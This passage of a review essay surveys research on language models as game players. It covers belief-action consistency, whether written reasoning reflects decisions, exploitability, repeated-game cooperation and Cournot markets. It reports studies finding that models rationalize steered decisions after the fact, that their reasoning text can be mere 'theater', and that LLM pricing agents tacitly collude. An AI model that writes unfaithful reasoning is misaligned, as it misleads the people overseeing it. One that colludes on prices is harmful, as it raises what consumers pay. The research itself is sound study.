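GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did reason before answering. Their stated beliefs were more accurate in almost every test, their updating declined more slowly, and they showed little preference for particular letters. But Sobotka and colleagues don't report a payoff comparison for these two models, so we don't know whether reasoning closes the gap in larger games.

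Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared different amounts of reasoning in the same model. Their tasks were medical diagnoses with no opponent, but the link between belief and choice is the same. They asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

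The method tests whether any roughly rational agent could hold the stated beliefs and make the same decisions, without assuming how the agent values each outcome. Such an agent's choices must meet two conditions.

- The stated probability must contain everything the model knows that affects its decision. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest of the group, the decision used information that the stated probability left out.
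- As the stated probability rises, the model must shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues prove that such an agent exists exactly when both conditions hold. Passing a test of these conditions would not prove that the model holds the belief, because a deceptive model could pass too.

The study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model setting and task failed the first condition. The failures were often small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Choices rose clearly with the stated probability in 9 combinations, as the second condition requires, and only one combination clearly violated it.

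More reasoning had little effect. Error fell by 6.2 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 4.9 percent with high reasoning, a difference well within the margin of error. So even a strong reasoning model's stated belief can fail to fully explain its decision, at least when the two come from separate conversations.

The match between beliefs and choices was much weaker in small models playing games. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three non-reasoning models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small card and board games. After each move, they separately prompted the model for its belief about the opponent's hidden cards or position. The moves were best responses to these beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for random moves.

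Part of this result comes from moves that never changed with the situation. Where the models did adjust their moves, two beat chance by 17 and 19 percentage points, and the third was slightly below chance. In addition, the prompt about beliefs described an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the prompt about moves didn't describe the opponent. Kingston and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models ignored their beliefs or held different beliefs when they moved.

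These findings seem to conflict with those of Zhang and Sarkar, whose models nearly always chose the best response to the belief in their written reasoning. Differences in procedure explain much of the gap. Zhang and Sarkar's models wrote the belief and the action in the same text, and the prompt's description of the opponent allowed only one correct belief. A language model produces each word from all the text before it, so a written belief can directly influence the action that follows. When the belief and the action come from separate conversations, the model has to form its belief again and may arrive at a different one.

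### Whether the written reasoning produced the choice

A model could also settle on an action first and then write a belief that justifies it, and the text would look just as consistent. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found evidence of this in reasoning models that were deciding whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the task, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it.

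How much written reasoning contributes to a model's answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes of the models' hidden states could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the answer emerged in the hidden states and the text at a much more similar pace, especially for DeepSeek R1. If games work the same way, written reasoning about a famous game may add little to a recalled answer, while reasoning about an unfamiliar payoff table is more likely to produce the choice.

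Probes can also mislead by detecting what a model is about to write rather than what it has decided. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a similar test on a smaller reasoning model did not find the final answer early. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79 percent of the time and the final answer only 30 percent of the time.

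The most direct evidence from a game is in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube. They had a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five kinds of opponent. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured its belief about its opponent and its likely action. The table compares these measurements at the start and end of the reasoning. In the table, a "grim" opponent is one that cooperates until the model first defects, then defects forever.

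| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after (%) | Probability of best action, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 → 88 | 27 → 83 |
| Always defects | 91 → 96 | 34 → 94 |
| Random | 0 → 26 | 32 → 87 |
| Grim | 10 → 21 | 41 → 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 → 51 | 71 → 35 |

The model did not fix its choice before it began reasoning. Its belief about the opponent typically settled between 29 and 88 percent of the way through the text, depending on the opponent, while its action settled only at the very end. Changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. When the researchers deleted a sentence about how consistently the opponent had cooperated, the model's predictions for later sentences changed.

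The prompt encouraged this order by telling the model to consider what the opponent was likely to do and then which action would serve it best. The model didn't always need a correct belief about its opponent to play well. It rarely recognised the random opponent but usually defected against it, which is the best response.

Tit-for-tat is the most informative case because the best response is to cooperate. When the model identified this opponent correctly, it tended to cooperate. As mutual defections built up in the record, it more often concluded that the opponent always defects, and it defected too. In 95 percent of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the text. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections, tit-for-tat looks identical to an opponent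 that always defects. The model's poor play against tit-for-tat is consistent with best-responding to a mistaken belief.

The written reasoning was still an incomplete record. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates hidden states into the words a model is inclined to produce. In 74 percent of rounds, it found words about exploitation that never appeared in the written reasoning. The method lists 20 candidate words at every point in a long text, which makes that figure less striking. The result also doesn't show that an unwritten fear of exploitation caused the defections.

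A better test would change only the written belief. Using the payoff table above, an experimenter could give the model no record of past rounds and stop it after it writes that the opponent plays A 70 percent of the time, then change 70 to 30 and let the model continue. If the written belief drives the choice, the model should switch from B to A.

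## Zero-sum games: play safe or exploit the opponent?

In a two-player zero-sum game, cooperation can't benefit both players, so a model's generosity is less likely to confound the results than in a prisoner's dilemma. If the game favours neither side, nobody can beat an equilibrium player on average, but that player may gain little from an opponent who plays badly. A best-responder gains more from such an opponent, but *StratFormer* (2026) points out that a best response can become highly exploitable if the prediction behind it is wrong.

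### The price of playing safe

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock wins more points than the other two moves. The table shows what a player earns for each combination of moves.

| Player's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Paper | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 3 | 2 |

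The two players' payoffs always add up to 4, so the game works like a zero-sum game. (The original table has the two players' labels the wrong way round, which would make scissors beat rock.)

In equilibrium, each player chooses rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against this mix, rock earns 2/4 + 1/2 + 4/4 = 2 on average, and paper and scissors also earn 2. The equilibrium mix earns an average of 2 per round against any opponent, even one who plays badly.

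If the opponent plays each move a third of the time, rock earns an average of about 2.33 points per round, paper 2 and scissors 1.67. Over 50 rounds, a player who always chooses rock would win by about 117 points to 83, while the equilibrium mix would tie at 100 each. But if the opponent notices and switches to paper, rock earns just 1 point per round. Always playing rock is therefore better than the equilibrium mix only if the player is more than 75 percent sure that the opponent will keep playing all three moves equally often rather than switch to paper.

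A player can also compromise by choosing rock in a quarter of rounds and using the equilibrium mix in the rest. This earns about 2.08 against the predictable opponent and never less than 1.75.

### Fixed habits against patterned bots

Zheng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including three reasoning models, and asked them to give a reason for each move. When the models played one another, they chose the three moves about equally often, as people do, rather than in the equilibrium proportions. This doesn't show that they couldn't find the equilibrium, because the prompt gave only the order of the payoffs (a win earns more than a tie, and a tie more than a loss) and the models had to learn the exact amounts from the results of each round.

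The models then played 50-round matches against two bots. The "win-stay" bot repeats a winning move and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its last one. The "lose-stay" bot repeats a losing move and, after a win, switches to the move that its last one beats. Each bot follows its rule 80 percent of the time and chooses at random after a tie. The table shows rounds won minus rounds lost, averaged over three matches for each model.

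| Player | Against the win-stay bot | Against the lose-stay bot |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | +6.0 | +0.7 |

A player who knew either bot's rule could win about 30 more rounds than they lost, so neither people nor models came close to exploiting the bots fully. Most individual models' results could also be luck, because a player choosing at random would usually score between −6.5 and +6.5 with three matches.

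The models averaged +4.5 against the win-stay bot and −6.4 against the lose-stay bot, and a single habit may explain both results. After a loss, many of the models usually switched to the move their previous move would have beaten. For example, a model that had just lost with scissors against rock would play paper next. Paper beats the win-stay bot, which probably repeats rock, but loses to the lose-stay bot, which probably switches to scissors. Zheng and colleagues found that the models kept this habit against both bots, while people adjusted. The models' success against the win-stay bot is therefore poor evidence that they had worked out its pattern.

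The habit is a best response to an opponent who repeats winning moves, as many people do. The models may have expected a typical human opponent and failed to revise that belief, or they may have followed familiar advice about the game.

### Learning a pattern over 300 rounds

Newer models seem better at detecting patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models play 300-round games of ordinary rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same bots in an earlier experiment. A win added 3 points and a loss subtracted 1, so the game was not strictly zero-sum, but the equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time. This strategy would win a third of the rounds against any of the bots.

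Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90 percent of the time. The simplest cycle through the three moves. Others copy or beat the opponent's last move, or react to whether they just won, lost or tied. The other eight adapt by counting patterns in the opponent's moves, predicting the next move and playing whatever beats it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule bots. They found the bots' patterns faster, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. The three models also did well against two bots that react to the last result, while people and the fourth model, GPT-OSS 120B, won at about the chance rate. Neither people nor models beat the most complex fixed-rule bot. GPT-OSS won less often as the games went on, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it struggled to use a long history.

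The comparison wasn't entirely equal. The people knew that each bot's strategy was fixed. The models' prompt didn't include this fact, but it did include an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy.

To find out how each player chose its moves, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. Each program had to predict a player's next move from the game so far. AlphaEvolve started with a program that gives every move a probability of one-third, as in equilibrium, and scored each new version on its accuracy and simplicity. For each player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

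Equilibrium was the worst predictor of every player's moves. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, typically gave about 49 percent probability to the move the model made.

All the selected programs keep a record of which moves have worked well. They also predict the opponent's next move and favour the best response to it, but they base this prediction on different information.

| Player | What its program counts |
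|---|---|
| People and GPT-OSS 120B | how often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | how often each move follows the opponent's previous move |
| GPT-5.1 | how often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves |

A bot that cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays all three equally often, so counting how often it plays each move doesn't help predict the next one. Counting which move follows each move does help, because paper nearly always comes after rock, which makes scissors the best response after the bot plays rock.

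Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they build more detailed models of their opponents. This is plausible, but the programs don't prove it. The program for people also records how well each move has done after each combination of the two players' previous moves. It can learn that scissors works well after the bot plays rock, without predicting that the bot will play paper next. A player who repeats what has worked can look much like one who predicts and best-responds. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about behaviour, not as descriptions of what happens inside a model.

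### Sound play in unfamiliar card games

Language models have probably read a great deal about rock-paper-scissors, so they may recall a strategy rather than work one out. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating 50 new two-player betting games. In one, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, may pay to look at one of the opponent's cards, and loses points for holding kings. Twelve models played 40,412 matches. They included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are close to the strongest models of December 2026.

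Each match was a single deal. The models didn't know who their opponent was and had no memory of earlier deals, so they could predict its play only from general expectations and the few moves they had seen. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, scoring 0.72 chips per game more than the average model, though its lead over the next three was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B ranked last, scoring 2.56 chips per game less than average.

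Results against an opponent with no weaknesses help show whether the best models won through sound play or by exploiting their opponents. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for 27 of the games and had ten of the models play against it. The five strongest broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

Breaking even is the best possible average result against an equilibrium player, but a model can break even without playing the equilibrium itself. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often. The result does show that the strongest models rarely make outright mistakes. In the solved games where Shadarevian and colleagues could score individual decisions, 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's moves were as good as any alternative, assuming both sides played the equilibrium for the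 rest of the deal. Many of the hardest games were too large to solve, so this figure leaves them out.

Three findings suggest that the best models' margins in the tournament also came mostly from sound play.

- Their lead over the weakest models was larger in games where a good move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. It was smaller in games where the best move depends more on the opponent.
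- Written reasoning about the player's own cards or later moves went with higher winnings in games that reward such reasoning. Reasoning about the opponent did not.
- More than half of the weakest models' losses to the top six came from deals in which they held poor cards. Their costliest mistake was calling a bet with a weak hand.

But the models had little reason to study their opponents in these games. In simulations with simple players, Shadarevian and colleagues compared the best action against a known opponent with the best action against opponents in general. The difference never exceeded 5 percent of the typical variation in a deal's result. Opponent modelling could matter much more over many deals, though.

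The models could exploit an opponent when they knew its strategy. In another experiment, they played against programs written by other models, and sometimes the prompt included the opponent's program. They earned an average of 0.72 more chips per game when they could see it. In five games where the best response could be calculated, Shadarevian and colleagues scored each model from 0 (the worst possible reply) to 1 (the best). With the program hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. With the program in the prompt, both scored about 1. Llama 3.3 scored 0.53 either way. The stronger models could therefore calculate a best response very well, but they could not reliably predict the opponent.

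Equilibrium play can win fewer chips than exploiting the opponent, as one three-card game shows. Everyone knows who holds the queen, so a bet against that player comes from someone with the king or the jack. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs 9 times out of 13 and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. But most models bet only when they had the king. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which was the right choice against opponents who never bluffed. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called with a queen, and lost six chips each time. Astra still won chips overall in this game, but its estimated strength was 0.95 chips below the average model's, an estimate based on few matches.

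### How exploitable the models are

A model that rarely makes mistakes may still be predictable, and an opponent who learns its strategy can exploit it. Nie and colleagues measured the exploitability of written strategies for unfamiliar payoff tables, but exploitability matters just as much in actual play.

Shadarevian and colleagues gave the models the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium requires a mixed strategy. The strongest models nearly always gave the same answer, much as models did in the 11–20 game. Yet an opponent who knew their choices there could have gained only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models on average, and 0.02 from GPT-6 Astra. These figures assume that the models played the equilibrium everywhere else, so their total exploitability could be higher.

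Predictability hurt the models much more in Foster's matching pennies games, which aren't strictly zero-sum but have only a mixed equilibrium. Foster used half of each model's answers to choose a reply for the opponent, then tested that reply on the other half. When the models had no random-number generator, the opponent earned 16 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 56 percent more against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with the other four models in between. When the models had a generator, the opponent's gain fell to 14 percent or less against every model.

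Private cards probably explain much of the difference. A poker player who always bets with a king and folds with a jack follows a fixed rule, but the opponent can't see the player's card and so can't be sure what the player will do. Matching pennies has no hidden cards, so a player who always makes the same choice is completely predictable.

Low exploitability isn't always a sign of skill either. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama 2 70B, now a very old model, for a move in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins. Twelve of the 13 allocations the model favoured were easy to beat, and its two most common ones left two battlefields empty. But it spread its choices across all 45 possible allocations almost at random, so no single reply would have gained much against it.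 Asking it to predict the opponent first helped only slightly.

Kempinski and colleagues then built three procedures around the model to improve its strategy over several rounds. In Blotto, all three began with random allocations.

- In the best-response version, the program tells the model that its opponent will probably play a move drawn from the previous round's strategy, and collects its suggested replies. It simulates those replies against the previous strategy and builds the next one from the winners.
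- The fictitious-play version works the same way, except that the opponent's moves come equally from all earlier rounds.
- The third version keeps a growing list of moves and calculates the equilibrium of a game limited to that list. It asks the model for replies to that equilibrium, adds the most common one and recalculates.

The best-response version had the highest peaks in Blotto but didn't improve steadily. Each strategy beat the one before it but could lose to an older one, so the strategies repeated every three rounds, as in rock, paper, scissors. Its exploitability reached 1, so an opponent who knew the current strategy could win every time. Fictitious play brought exploitability down to 0.22, and the third version brought it down to 0.27. Much of this improvement came from the simulations and equilibrium calculations around the model. Still, the results show why best-responding to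 a single predicted strategy is risky, even when the response is correct.

### Against an opponent that adapts

The adaptive bots in Wang and colleagues' experiment most directly test whether a model can resist an opponent that models it in turn. People and GPT-OSS won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest bots, so they would have done better by choosing at random. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won slightly more than a third. They were too unpredictable for these bots to exploit, but they gained little from how predictably the bots chose their own moves.

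Success against a simple bot doesn't guarantee success against a smarter one. The programs that best described the players all predict the opponent's next move, but none accounts for an opponent who may be doing the same. An opponent could use such a program to anticipate the model's moves. The programs predicted moves much better than chance, though they might do worse if the model changed its play in response.

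A more deceptive opponent could play predictably at first and then switch. In Zheng and colleagues' game, a model that always plays rock gains a third of a point per round over the equilibrium mix while its opponent plays all three moves equally. Once the opponent switches to paper, the model loses one point per round compared with that mix. If it took 17 rounds to adjust, it would lose the advantage it had built over 50 rounds. None of the bots in these experiments switched this way.

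Specialised game-playing programs can combine safety with exploitation. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learned by playing against earlier versions of itself. In two simplified forms of poker, it won significantly more from flawed opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies. A language model agent could similarly start from the equilibrium and move only partway towards the best response until it has more evidence about its opponent.

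## Repeated games: does play settle into an equilibrium?

In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play. One example is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Rules like this create equilibria that the one-shot game doesn't have, including some in which the players cooperate.

### Cooperation as an equilibrium

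*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, so neither player knows which round will be the last.

Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, and each expects a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3 / (1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 0 from then on, because the other player will never cooperate again. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4. At δ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting is worth 5.

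Temporary punishment can also sustain cooperation. If both players defect for three rounds after a defection and then cooperate again, a defector gets 5 once and then 0 for three rounds, instead of 3 in each of the four rounds. Cooperation then requires 3 × (1 + δ + δ² + δ³) ≥ 5, which holds when δ is at least about 0.42.

Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is, because neither player gains by cooperating with someone who will defect regardless. Two agents can therefore settle into an equilibrium in which both earn less than they would by cooperating.

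### Replying to a move or to a strategy

A best-responder in a repeated game can form a belief about the opponent's next move or about its whole strategy, and the two beliefs can lead to opposite choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who looks only one move ahead will always defect, even if its predictions are perfect, because defection is dominant in a single round. A player who recognises that its opponent is playing grim trigger, and expects the game to last long enough, will cooperate.

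Players need to look only one move ahead in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend time together but prefer different activities. In Kang's version, they earn 10 and 7 if both choose J, 7 and 10 if both choose F, and nothing if they choose differently. The best reply to any predicted move is to match it. If one player alternates between J and F, the other should alternate in step, so no threat of punishment is needed to sustain the pattern.

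### GPT-4's first repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known early experiments on these games in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are not reasoning models and are far less capable than the models of December 2026. The models played against one another, simple programmed strategies and people, in games with two actions per player and a limited number of rounds.

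The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving, defecting for the rest of the game if its opponent defected just once.

This looks like grim trigger, but a best-responder might do the same, because defecting earns more in every remaining round if the opponent keeps cooperating regardless. An opponent that returns to cooperation only after GPT-4 does would be a better test, because GPT-4 would then earn less by continuing to defect.

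In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated between the two options. It did better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought, which also improved its coordination with people. This suggests that GPT-4 could often predict its partner but didn't use the prediction unless prompted, much like the older models whose choices didn't make full use of the beliefs decoded from them.

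Somewhat newer models varied widely in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 agents came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o agents coordinated moderately, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Llama's result is hard to explain as equilibrium play because both players lose whenever they choose different activities.

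### When learning leads to equilibrium

*Rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who start with probabilities for their opponents' possible strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always best-respond. If the players' initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen, a condition known as the grain of truth, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

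A player can learn to predict an opponent who is also learning, because a strategy is a rule for responding to any history, and that rule can include how the opponent learns. The rule stays the same even as the opponent's actions change over time.

The grain-of-truth condition is hard to guarantee. Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that players often can't both hold beliefs broad enough to cover their opponents' likely strategies and best-respond after every possible history. Norman (2022) avoided much of this problem in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games* by requiring accurate predictions and good replies only for the histories that actually occur.

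Kang extends these results to language models. A model's output is partly random, so it can't reliably choose the exact best response. Kang instead assumes that an agent picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and best-responds to it. An agent that is 90 percent sure it faces grim trigger and 10 percent sure it faces constant defection would cooperate 90 percent of the time.

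The agent loses little by using this procedure once it is nearly certain which hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected loss, as a share of the full range of possible payoffs, is at most 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). With probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the limit is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. With 99 and 1 percent, it is about 0.02.

Kang proves that if all players learn to predict the course of play and eventually choose nearly best responses, their play will almost certainly stay close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game from some round onward. For agents that sample hypotheses in this way, the proof relies on three main assumptions.

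- Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses, and the opponent's true strategy is on it.
- The agent's experience eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for a different plan.
- The game is not one like rock-paper-scissors, where each player would be worse off if the opponent could see their move and reply to it.

The last condition compares two payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to a single move gets −1 against the best reply, but can get at least 0 by best-responding to any mix the opponent plays. The first payoff is lower for both players, so the theorem doesn't cover the game. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, both payoffs are 0, so the theorem applies.

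The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes or predict which equilibrium the players will reach. The agent from the earlier example has a 10 percent chance of defecting in the first round. If it does, and its opponent in fact plays grim trigger, both players then defect forever. This is also an equilibrium, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the next move, as in social chain-of-thought. If their predictions become accurate, their play converges to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

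Both results depend on good learning, so they may not hold for models whose belief updating deteriorates over a long game.

### Five games with Qwen

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5 27B, a small open model. Two copies of the model played each other for 200 rounds, and from then on the game had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. The games were the Battle of the Sexes, the prisoner's dilemma, and three games based on markets and aid. Each combination of game and procedure ran 20 times.

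| Game | One-shot equilibrium | Cooperative target |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | both brands cut prices | the brands take turns cutting prices |
| Samaritan | the helper helps, the recipient shirks | the helper helps, the recipient works |
| Lemons | the seller offers low quality, the buyer refuses | the seller offers high quality, the buyer buys |

Kang compared three ways of choosing an action. In the direct procedure, the model chose its action with reasoning turned off. In the predict-first procedure, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a reply. In the sampling procedure, it selected one opponent strategy from a menu, and a program then simulated possible replies and picked the best.

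Kang scored play in rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The lenient score counted any action pair that belonged to either the one-shot equilibrium or the cooperative target, while the strict score counted only the target. For the strict score, Kang described the target strategy in the prompt and told the model to "strongly expect" the other player to follow it.

In another experiment, the players didn't know the payoffs and saw only their own noisy rewards. The table shows the percentage of successful rounds for the direct, predict-first and sampling procedures, in that order.

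| Game | Lenient, payoffs known | Strict, payoffs known | Lenient, payoffs unknown | Strict, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15 / 72.7 |
| Promotions | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60 / 90.5 | 5 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
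| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10 / 5 / 75 |

The high lenient scores are weak evidence of strategic skill. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count. In the Samaritan game, a round counts whenever the helper helps, whatever the recipient does, and helping is the helper's dominant action.

The difference between the procedures is much clearer in the strict scores. Kang concludes that agents can sustain cooperation if they infer the opponent's strategy and consider the future, but not if they look only one move ahead.

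### How much the procedure contributes

The program and the prompt account for much of the near-perfect strict scores. In the sampling procedure, the language model only names a strategy, and the prompt has already suggested which one. The program then calculates the best response and chooses the action. If the model repeats the suggested strategy, the program finds that cooperation is the best response and cooperates. When the payoffs are unknown, the program also learns them, using a list of candidate payoffs that includes the true ones.

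In the predict-first procedure, by contrast, the model is told to imagine the outcome of each action in the current round, given its prediction, and choose the action with the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that correctly follows these instructions will defect, so its score of 0 is weak evidence about whether it could have planned further ahead.

Short-sightedness can't explain the score of 0 in the Battle of the Sexes either. Kang notes in an appendix that players don't need to care about the future there, because matching the partner is already the best choice in each round. A model that believed the prompt would have predicted the partner's move on the target path and matched it. The predict-first model may have ignored the prompt's suggestion.

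The set of strategies available to the players matters just as much. Kang checks the theorem's assumptions for a menu of eight strategies per player. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are grim trigger and seven fixed patterns, such as constant defection or alternation. Every fixed pattern includes a defection within the first four rounds, so after four rounds of mutual cooperation, only grim trigger is consistent with the observed play.

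Kang deliberately leaves "always cooperate" off this menu. It looks identical to grim trigger as long as both players cooperate, but a player does best to defect against an unconditional cooperator and to keep cooperating against grim trigger. An agent that considered both strategies possible would sometimes sample the wrong one and defect. An agent facing real opponents can't rule out such cases in advance.

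The experiments also match the theorem less closely than they appear to. The program may have used a larger menu of strategies than the one in the proof, and the prisoner's dilemma runs replaced grim trigger with a three-round punishment. Each agent samples a new hypothesis every round, so its actual strategy is the whole sampling procedure, which the menu doesn't include.

The experiments show that a language model combined with a planning program can sustain cooperation, but not that the model would do so by itself. They don't include a comparison in which the same model, with reasoning turned on, chooses its own actions without a menu or a suggested strategy. Kang also planned a version with a known final round, which would help show whether the prospect of future rounds matters, but reports no results from it.

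### Why firms may restrict output

The same question about cooperation arises in markets, where cooperation between firms raises prices for customers. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns a profit of (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, and its best response is to produce (90 − q₂) / 2.

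| Situation | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Highest joint profit | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Firm 1 best-responds to 22.5 | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 | 759 |

Both firms gain by restricting output, but each could gain more by expanding while the other restricts. If both start at 22.5 and best-respond to the other's last output, each produces 33.75, then about 28.1, then 30.9, and soon settles near 30.

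The threat of returning permanently to 30 can sustain the high price. A firm that expands gains about 127 once and then loses 112.5 in every later period, so restricting output is worthwhile if the probability of another period is at least 9/17, or about 53 percent. A price above the one-shot equilibrium can therefore occur in an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the price alone doesn't show that the firms are playing one.

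### Language models as competing firms

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents that set prices for competing firms reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. The researchers identified concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices, which suggests that the agents expected rivals to retaliate against price cuts.

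Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, followed up with a simulated market in which firms chose output instead of price. Each firm also decided how much to invest in reducing its costs, up to a fixed limit. The agents saw their own results, total output and the price, but not the formulas behind them or the type of opponent they faced. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, none of which is a reasoning model.

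Against a firm that always played the one-shot equilibrium, GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs, after an average of 30 periods. GPT-4o did so in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. GPT-4 also reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that best-responded to the previous period's output.

By contrast, two copies of GPT-4 did not settle at the equilibrium output or price in nine runs of 300 periods. They often produced well below the equilibrium quantity, sometimes only half as much. Average prices were between 10 and more than 80 percent above the equilibrium price, and the price was at times more than double it. Profits were usually above the equilibrium level too, though not always evenly shared.

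Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 restricted output deliberately. It could optimise, since it invested close to the best amount, and it had found the equilibrium against the other two kinds of opponent. They also simulated both firms switching to best-responding from each point in the experiments. Output always returned to the equilibrium, after about three periods on average.

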